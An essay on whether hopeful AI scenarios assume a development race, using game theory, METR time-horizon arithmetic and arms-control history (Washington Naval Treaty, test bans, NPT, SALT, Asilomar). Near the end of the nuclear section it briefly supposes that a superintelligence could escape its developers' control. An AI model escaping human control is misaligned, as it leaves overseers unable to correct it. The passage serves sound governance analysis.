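# Why optimistic AI futures still assume a race, and whether alternatives exist

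## What it means to assume a race, and how to tell slowing from regulating

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Many published accounts of AI going well include such a race. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats the speed of rivals as a condition to plan around, and his hopeful future depends on a coalition of democracies staying ahead, at least for a time. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead treats that speed as something governments can negotiate. Its hopeful future depends on the United States and China agreeing to go slower, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

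A few terms recur in this argument. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training and running those models takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centers. Nearly every proposal for a slower pace involves compute, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

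Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes it as a loop: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort yields a more capable model. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still weaken the second step, so that extra labour stops helping. Part of the loop is already running. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic in October 2026. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic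 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The loop matters because it could let a lead of a few months widen by itself. That would make it more valuable to get there first and more disastrous to lose to a rival who secretly broke an agreement.

### Four questions and four verdicts

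Assuming a race here means treating rivals' speed of AI development as something no agreement or law could change. A forecast can describe a race without assuming this. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They place its arrival roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their condition leaves the speed of development open to human choice, and assuming a race means dropping that condition.

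Four questions bring the assumption to the surface in any scenario or proposal:

1. Does it treat rivals' speed as fixed?
2. Does the good outcome need one side to stay ahead?
3. Does anything in it make a capability arrive later for all the parties it covers?
4. What happens if someone defects, meaning breaks the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage?

A plan can treat a rival's speed as changeable and still assume a race. For example, the United States could use export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to other countries) to hold China back while American companies go as fast as they can. The good outcome still requires one side to stay ahead, and nothing delays the capability for both. Another plan might call for everyone to slow down but include no way to deal with defection, so it describes an outcome people might like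 without a way to maintain it.

Based on the answers, each scenario or proposal gets one of four verdicts. In *race kept and won*, the good outcome depends on the right side getting there first. In *race kept and regulated*, the competitors go on at much the same speed, and rules on testing, disclosure or use are supposed to make that safe. *Race left out without explanation* covers futures in which competition is missing and the author doesn't explain why. That can be reasonable for someone who only wants to describe a good life with AI, but readers can't tell whether anyone could get there. The last verdict, *race ended by a stated mechanism*, can apply even if the mechanism is a bad one, but it requires an agreement or law that slows every party it covers, and some account of how the parties would check compliance and respond to cheating.

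### What slowing looks like in numbers

The third question depends on the distinction between slowing regimes and race-regulating rules. A slowing regime is an agreement or law that makes a given capability arrive later than it otherwise would for all the parties it covers. A race-regulating rule governs testing, disclosure or use and leaves the speed of development roughly unchanged. Both take developers' time and money, so both can appear to outsiders to slow development.

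METR's "time horizons" make the difference easy to calculate. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

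METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't need two hours, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also can't do everything a person does in two hours. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can score, and most jobs are messier.

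Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Suppose the capability of concern is a horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a working year for one person. Getting there from 27 hours means growing by a factor of 37, and

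$$\log_2(1000/27) \approx 5.2$$

so it takes about 5.2 doublings. The table compares three cases, on the simplifying assumption that developers release a model as soon as they have it unless a rule prevents them. The three-month testing period is an invented figure.

| Case | Doubling time | Developers have a 1,000-hour model | The public has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 3.6 months | after 19 months | after 19 months |
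| Three months of testing before release | 3.6 months | after 19 months | after 22 months |
| A rule that halves the rate | 7.2 months | after 38 months | after 38 months |

The testing rule moves only the release date, and by the same three months at every level of capability. The delay from a halved rate keeps growing, reaching 19 months at a horizon of 1,000 hours and about 31 months at 10,000. A rule about release also doesn't restrict what a developer does with a model beforehand. In the second row, the company has its 1,000-hour model at month 19 and can immediately use it to work on a successor. A rule that barred this internal use until the tests were complete might well slow development, even if legislators also called it a testing rule. Whether a law slows development therefore depends on which stage of the process it restricts, whatever its title.

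This is an illustration, not a forecast, partly because the rate has changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days over its whole record, which begins with models from 2019. At those rates, 1,000 hours would be about 22 or 34 months away, respectively. Halving the November 2026 rate would give a doubling time of 7.2 months, or about 219 days, which is only a little longer than the 196-day average.

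The starting point is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move the arrival of a 1,000-hour model by about four months at the current rate, or nearly nine months at half that rate.

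Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which is mildly reassuring for an extrapolation that starts at 27 hours, although 1,000 hours is still a long way from there.

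Naam (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does in real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates, estimates extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal use, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, nearly the whole distance in the example. If Naam is right, the dates in the table could be far too early for the work companies actually give to AI. The two-to-one ratio between the last row and the first would not change, but only because the example assumes it. Whether any real agreement could halve the rate is an empirical question that the arithmetic can't answer.

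### Two games and what checking can do

Whether rivals would accept a slower pace depends on what each expects to gain by racing while the other holds back. Game theory has two standard models of this choice. In both, A and B (two companies or two states) each choose to go slow or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result for each player is to race alone:

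| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by going slow. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by going slow. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 if both had gone slow. Reassuring A that B will go slow would not stop the race, because A would take advantage of B by racing anyway.

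The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each could catch a hare alone. It swaps the 3s and the 4s:

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to go slow if B does, and races only out of fear that B will. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B going slow. Going slow is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A goes slow when *p* is above two thirds. If both sides become confident enough that the other will go slow, neither has a reason to cheat and nobody needs to police the deal. But if A sees more than a one-in-three chance that B will race, A races, even though both would rather cooperate.

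Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, helps in both games. Suppose that B catches A cheating with probability *q*, early enough to resume racing, so that both then get 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating is now worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) to A, against 3 for keeping the deal, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* is above one half. In the stag hunt, if each side has an even chance of catching the other in time, the confidence A needs that B will keep the deal falls from two thirds to two fifths, because A loses less if B cheats and gains less by cheating itself.

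Detection is early enough only if it comes well within the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. In many disputes, the threat of retaliation in later rounds deters cheating, but recursive self-improvement could remove those later rounds if whoever gets ahead stays ahead.

Which game the AI race resembles depends on what the winner would get. For someone who expects the winner to hold a controllable superintelligence and lasting power over everyone else, it looks like a prisoner's dilemma. The physicist Max Tegmark, replying to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars*, contends that only the machines would win a race between the United States and China. If he is right, a country gains nothing by racing alone, and the temptation in the first table disappears. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, the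 case for the AI Futures Project's plan rests on the fear that drives the stag hunt. Under the plan, each country could take the time it needs without worrying that the other was cutting corners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes a lack of trust and builds in verification, with limits on the number of calculations in a training run and tracking of AI chips. That design seems safer when neither side can be sure which game the other thinks it is playing.

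### What to ask of past agreements

Governments have tried to hold back other technologies, and writers on AI cite those cases both for and against the idea that AI can be held back. For each agreement, we need to establish what it capped, how the parties checked compliance, what it delayed, and where the effort moved instead.

Negotiators can cap only what they can define and, usually, count. For AI, the obvious thing to cap is compute, but under a cap on compute alone, researchers could still get more capability out of the same chips. The 2025 draft agreement would therefore restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training, though research is much harder to observe. How quickly inspectors can detect a violation matters as much as how they detect it, because they need to catch it within the breakout time.

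Delay is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires judging when the technology would have arrived without an agreement. A state may agree to give up a weapon it had already decided not to build, in which case it would comply perfectly but the agreement would cause no delay. It is also a mistake to conclude that an agreement achieved nothing because the technology eventually arrived, since the agreement may have delayed it by ten years.

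When a treaty closes off one line of work, engineers and budgets may move to a substitute that the treaty doesn't cover. If the substitute is just as dangerous and arrives just as fast, the agreement has only redirected the race. But the parties still gain something if the substitute takes longer to build or does less harm.

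## 1922 to 2026: Naval and nuclear agreements that slowed an arms race, and those that did not

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the main measure of military power. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold in four years, and the United States wanted a "Navy Second to None", as the American defence analyst Matthew Costlow recounts. The three governments met France and Italy in Washington that November. In February 1922 all five signed a treaty that largely stopped the building of new capital ships for almost fifteen years.

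The treaty limited the size of each fleet and the power of each ship. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships once they had replaced their old ones, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, none of the five could start building one until November 1931.

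The treaty listed by name the 70 ships that the five navies could keep: 22 British, 18 American, and 10 each for Japan, France and Italy. The navies had to dispose of most of their other ships covered by the treaty, including some still under construction. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing to scrap 66 ships. The final agreement differed in its details. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total scrapping at more than 1.6 million tons. Owners had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make a ship useless for war and another year to finish disposing of it, usually by sinking or breaking it up. The US Navy sank the battleship *Washington* when it was about three-quarters complete.

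There were no inspectors, and each government only had to tell the others when it authorised, began and finished a replacement ship, and how big the ship was. For battleships that was probably enough. They took three or four years to build, in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch, so a violation would have been visible near its start, years before the ship was finished. Smaller violations were easier to hide, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit.

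In 1921 Britain and Japan had plans for battleships with 18-inch guns, which the treaty ruled out. Japan had hoped to have its ships by about 1927, but the first battleship to carry such guns, Japan's *Yamato*, entered service in December 1941, some fourteen years later. Even without the treaty, Japan might not have been able to afford the ships on time.

The halt outlasted its original ten years. In the first article of the 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers gave up their right to start replacement ships from 1931 to 1936, again with some exceptions. In December 1934 Japan, whose naval hardliners had resented the unequal ratio from the beginning, gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty. The Washington limits ended on 31 December 1936, and Britain began two battleships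 the next day.

Much of the effort had meanwhile moved into cruisers, although Hughes had promised that the 1922 treaty "absolutely ends" the naval race. The treaty limited the size and armament of cruisers but not their number. Drawing on the naval historians Sadao Asada and Stephen Roskill, Costlow shows that Japan took the lead in designing heavy cruisers and intended them as substitutes for battleships. They were poor substitutes because a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns could not fight a battleship on equal terms. In 1930 the three largest navies agreed to cap cruisers too.

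Aircraft carriers were a more consequential outlet for naval competition. The treaty capped their tonnage but let each navy convert two ships it would otherwise have had to scrap into large carriers. The United States and Japan both did so, and Japan's two conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty had limited battleships, which admirals valued most, while letting navies gain experience with the carriers that would replace them.

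### Would the navies have stopped anyway?

A common objection to arms control is that treaties only record what the parties already wanted. Costlow applies this objection to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to save money. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had designed a fleet of eight battleships and eight cruisers, all less than eight years old, but admitted privately that there was "no chance" of building it. On this view, the economic downturn of the early 1920s, not the treaty, ended the battleship race.

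Costlow also reproduces contrary evidence. During the conference, Katō asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo whether he could accept 60% of the American tonnage, although Japan's minimum had been 70%. They told him to accept, because if the talks collapsed there would be "naval building competition, far keener than at present", and Japan would lose it. President Warren Harding was prepared to threaten such a competition. If the other countries refused to agree, he said, "the United States is going to go to it".

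So the governments wanted to build less if their rivals did too, and expected to build more otherwise. This situation is close to a stag hunt. No government with that preference could act on it alone, but the 1922 treaty let them do so together. The two keels Britain laid in January 1937 suggest that the limits were still binding at the end, although they are weaker evidence about the 1920s, when money was short and war seemed remote.

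The objection does hold for the conditions that made a deal possible. Governments already wanted to save money before the treaty, and Japan and Britain agreed to it partly because they knew American shipyards could outbuild them. A government that thought it could win the race at a bearable cost would have had less reason to sign.

Costlow's other criticism is harder to answer. The United States and Britain often built less than the treaty allowed, partly because politicians expected further limits and didn't want to waste money on ships they might have to scrap. Two years' notice then gave them time to respond to Japan's rearmament, but they were slow to rearm themselves. By September 1941 Japan's leaders believed the American navy would overtake theirs within about a year, which gave them a reason to attack soon.

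### The Baruch Plan: control before the race

The most ambitious proposal to control nuclear weapons came before the nuclear arms race began. In March 1946, a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. The same mines and enrichment plants could supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what their owners intended. The group proposed replacing those owners with an International Atomic Development Authority, which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes it, would own and control every "dangerous" step in producing nuclear fuel, from uranium mining to enrichment.

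The group was trying to lengthen breakout time. If no country owned such plants, a country that wanted a bomb would have to seize one, and everyone would notice. The group also wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, named after its delegate, Andrei Gromyko. Under that plan, countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then work out controls. The Soviets also wanted to keep the veto, and saw foreign inspectors with wide powers as spies.

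Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its small stock of bombs, and everything its scientists had learned, until the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme, which Stalin had made a priority in August 1945. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to give up their bombs with no means of checking that anyone else was complying. The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote meant little without Soviet consent. Talks dragged on until the first Soviet test in 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed only in 1957.

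*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The order of the steps seems to have mattered at least as much, since either plan would have left one side exposed for years. It is also unclear whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that left the Soviet Union without a bomb. Even so, influential people did consider giving up a monopoly. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) treats this as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

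### Test bans: one moved the tests, the other nearly ended them

A nuclear explosion shows designers whether a new warhead works, so a ban on testing could slow development as well as reduce fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made the first attempt in November 1958, when they informally paused testing after a rush to finish their tests. *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation*, a yearbook chapter, lists 116 nuclear explosions in 1958, up from 55 in 1957, and none in 1959. The pause collapsed in September 1961, and the countries with nuclear weapons carried out 178 tests in 1962, still the record for a single year.

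In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side could detect explosions from a distance.

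The treaty moved most nuclear testing underground but did not stop it. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before 1964, and did so 494 times afterwards. Worldwide, 1,456 of the 2,056 nuclear tests in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* took place after 1963, or about 71%. France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. In the terms used for AI, the treaty was a race-regulating rule. It spared people a great deal of radioactive fallout, but weapons designers could still get most of what they needed from underground tests.

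The testing halt of the 1990s went much further. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature. Countries conducted about 52 tests a year from 1964 to 1990, compared with ten confirmed tests in total from 1997 to late 2026. India and Pakistan conducted two each in 1998, and North Korea conducted the other six, the last in September 2017.

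The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* distinguishes treaties that cap the number of weapons, such as New START, the last limit on American and Russian arsenals, from a test ban, which restrains their quality. This is the distinction that matters most for AI. Designers rely on tests to show that a new design performs as intended, so a halt to testing makes it harder to develop new types of warhead, even in a country that is free to build more of the old ones.

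How much harder a test ban makes weapons development depends on what the country already knows. The United States carried out 1,030 tests, Russia and the Soviet Union 715, and China 45. In a 2012 report quoted by the Hoover Institution, the US National Research Council judged that very small secret explosions might help Russia maintain its arsenal but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities beyond its test experience. The United States has invested heavily in ways to check its warheads without exploding them, including computer simulation, but these substitutes are better at preserving old designs than at proving radically new ones.

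One could also object that the parties halted testing because they already had what they wanted. After a thousand tests, another one probably taught American designers little. But France does not fit this explanation well. It had paused testing in 1992, then carried out six more tests in 1995 and early 1996 before stopping for good. A government that had lost interest in testing would not have needed a final series. Like the rush of tests in 1958, the French series suggests that any AI cap with a start date would give developers a reason to finish their biggest training runs first.

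The CTBT has done this even though it has never entered into force. Nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States, have not ratified it. More than 300 monitoring stations listen for explosions, but inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes the result: the United States has accused China of a very small test in June 2020, the seismic data are inconclusive, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian military to prepare options for testing in response, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests*. As of October 2026, no state was openly violating the ban.

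### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a limit on newcomers

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared there would be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

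The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, deserves some of the credit for how few countries have nuclear weapons. Countries without them promised not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors account for their nuclear material. But Kennedy's forecast of how far the weapons would spread may have been too pessimistic, and American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their work. It's hard to say how many countries went without nuclear weapons because of the treaty.

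At first, IAEA inspectors mostly visited the sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere, and the agency then sought wider access. North Korea instead left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The NPT also let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their arsenals, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. It delayed or prevented a first bomb for many of its members, but it did not slow the leading nuclear powers. A similar deal for AI would stop new countries from training the most capable models while American and Chinese developers kept racing at full speed.

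### From launchers to warheads, 1972 to 2026

The first treaties to limit the superpowers' own arsenals came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their missile launchers for five years. The freeze allowed the United States 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, so neither side would have to admit inspectors.

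SALT I capped the launchers that satellites could count, but a satellite can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. American engineers had already learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. By the late 1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, or roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers, all within the freeze. Soviet engineers followed with missiles that could carry up to ten, and the destructive capacity of both arsenals multiplied despite the cap.

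A cap on compute alone has the same weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* states a preference for limiting what a trained system can do, but it limits the number of calculations used in training because that is easier to define and measure. It would also restrict research and let a central body adjust the thresholds. Those provisions would have to close the kind of gap that the 1972 agreement left by not limiting multiple warheads.

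The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as the launcher freeze, comes closer to a limit on capability. Each side could defend two sites, later one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. The treaty also banned developing or testing whole categories of missile defence, including systems based at sea or in space. It lasted until the United States left in 2002. Some of that restraint was easy to accept because the technology of the time worked badly. The United States shut down its single permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. But in the 1980s the ban on testing was an obstacle to President Reagan's plans for defences in space.

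Later treaties capped the warheads themselves, once both sides would admit inspectors. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. New START, in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Worldwide stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The treaties made those cuts visible and harder to reverse, but the end of the Cold War was probably the larger cause. Costlow points to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, although Reagan's negotiating position had barely changed. The objection that treaties follow politics is stronger here than for 1922.

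Politics also undid New START. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, observes that agreements between two countries can avoid gridlock but may break down after events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) notes that this left Russia and the United States without a bilateral limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades, and mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months.

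A successor would probably have to include China, which has little reason to accept a freeze. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Before the meeting, Trump said that China would offer to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and called that "a hard thing" to do. Baruch and Gromyko had faced a similar difficulty over who should give something up first.

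### Which limits would slow AI

A cap on the number of AI models would achieve little. Slowing AI means delaying capabilities that nobody has yet, and few of these agreements did that for every party. The last column below shows how much notice a country had to give before leaving an agreement.

| Agreement | Limit on numbers | Limit on new capability | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of capital ships and carriers | Size and guns of each ship; halt on most new capital ships | Two years |
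| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | None | Little, since underground tests continued | Three months |
| NPT, 1968 | None | A first bomb, for countries without one | Three months |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers | Little | Six months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Interceptors and sites | Whole categories of missile defence | Six months |
| CTBT, 1996 (not in force) | None | New warhead designs that need explosive tests | Six months |
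| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads and launchers | Little | Three months |

The Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty and the halt in nuclear testing are the best precedents for an agreement to slow AI development. Each restricted a step that engineers could not easily skip or hide, such as building a large hull or setting off an explosion. A large training run may be a comparable step, because developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Seismometers can't detect a training run, but it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which may make it hard to hide.

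The notice periods in these treaties would work badly in an AI agreement. A battleship took more than two years to build, longer than the two-year notice period. At the late-2026 rate, METR's time horizons would triple during six months' notice and grow a hundredfold in two years. A country that gave notice and resumed training at once might finish before the others had agreed on a response. An AI agreement would therefore need to keep its limits in force throughout the notice period and for some time after a withdrawal.

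The old treaties also offer no model for deciding when a slowdown should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys eight agreements, among them the Washington treaty, the NPT, START and the Biological Weapons Convention. None specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because its purpose had been achieved. Most instead set out how a single country may leave. An agreement to hold AI back until it is safe would need a test of safety that rivals could accept. It would also have to last. New START ran for fifteen years and the Washington limits for a little over thirteen. The deal in *AI 2040* would need to last roughly as long to delay superintelligence until 2040.

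### Where the comparison breaks down

Battleships had no commercial use, so the governments that scrapped them saved money. AI chips also run hospitals' software and companies' accounts, and slowing AI development would mean giving up some of the benefits of better models. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because it sees AI as a general-purpose capability for which countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a good argument against copying New START but a weaker one against limiting the inputs, since chips and chip factories are physical and Acheson and Lilienthal's group had already planned for a technology with both peaceful and military uses. The think tank also argues that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone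 else while it caught up, which is a reason to insist on verification.

A more serious difference is that a trained model can be copied. Someone who stole the model's file, unlike someone who stole a warhead, could run as many copies as the available chips allowed, without repeating the training. In 1922 a navy could prove that it had disposed of a ship by sinking it, but no government could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. Verification for AI therefore has to work mainly before and during training.

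Finally, a nuclear warhead stays in its bunker until someone decides to use it, which is why governments have been able to live with thousands of them for decades. If a superintelligence could escape its developers' control, the first one might be as dangerous as the thousandth, in which case a high limit like those in SALT would offer no protection. The same danger gives each country a reason to hold back whatever its rivals do. The naval powers had no such reason in 1922, because their own battleships could not turn on them. But this reason will only persuade leaders who believe in the danger and think their own developers are as likely to lose control as anyone else's.

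## 1972 to 2025: Biological and industrial technologies that were held back

A microbe that escapes from a laboratory can infect the people who made it, so biologists have sometimes had a reason for caution that the naval powers lacked. Profit, prestige and military advantage were still incentives for development. Restraint has generally lasted longest where those incentives were weak, or where something safer could provide the same benefits.

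### Recombinant DNA: a pause of seven months

By 1972 biochemists could splice together DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a pioneer of the method at Stanford University, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that those genes could get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be sure he and his staff were safe.

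By the summer of 1973, other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop the experiments that worried them most until an international conference had assessed the hazards. These included giving bacteria new toxins and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Nobody inspected laboratories, but as far as anyone knows every researcher complied.

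The conference met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that lawyers warned the scientists about their legal responsibilities if an accident happened. Most of the roughly 150 scientists concluded that the work should go ahead under strict rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). At the middle level of biological containment, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

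The moratorium lasted about seven months, and Stanford filed for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer technique during it, in November 1974. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines impeded some of their competitors. A Harvard team had to take its insulin experiment to a British military laboratory to find a P4 facility, while Genentech built its gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted much less.

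Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from Asilomar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites it as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research, and the Asilomar guidelines did rule out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites it to show that risky research can continue under careful controls without losing scientific progress, and quotes Berg's recollection in 2008 that no experiment had harmed public health in 33 years. The second reading fits the dates better, because Asilomar was a short pause followed by regulated growth, and what lasted was a set of rules that regulated the race.

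Those rules worked partly because the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money. Frontier AI developers have no comparable funder. The guidelines also let biologists make the new organisms in containment and learn how dangerous they were. Within a few years they found that the danger was minimal and began to relax the rules. Learning this way is safe only if the containment works the first time, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that it would.

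### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Members may still keep dangerous microbes in quantities justified by peaceful work such as vaccine research, so whether a stock is legal depends on its purpose. The negotiators did not provide for inspectors, who would have had the same trouble judging intent as at a uranium enrichment plant. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

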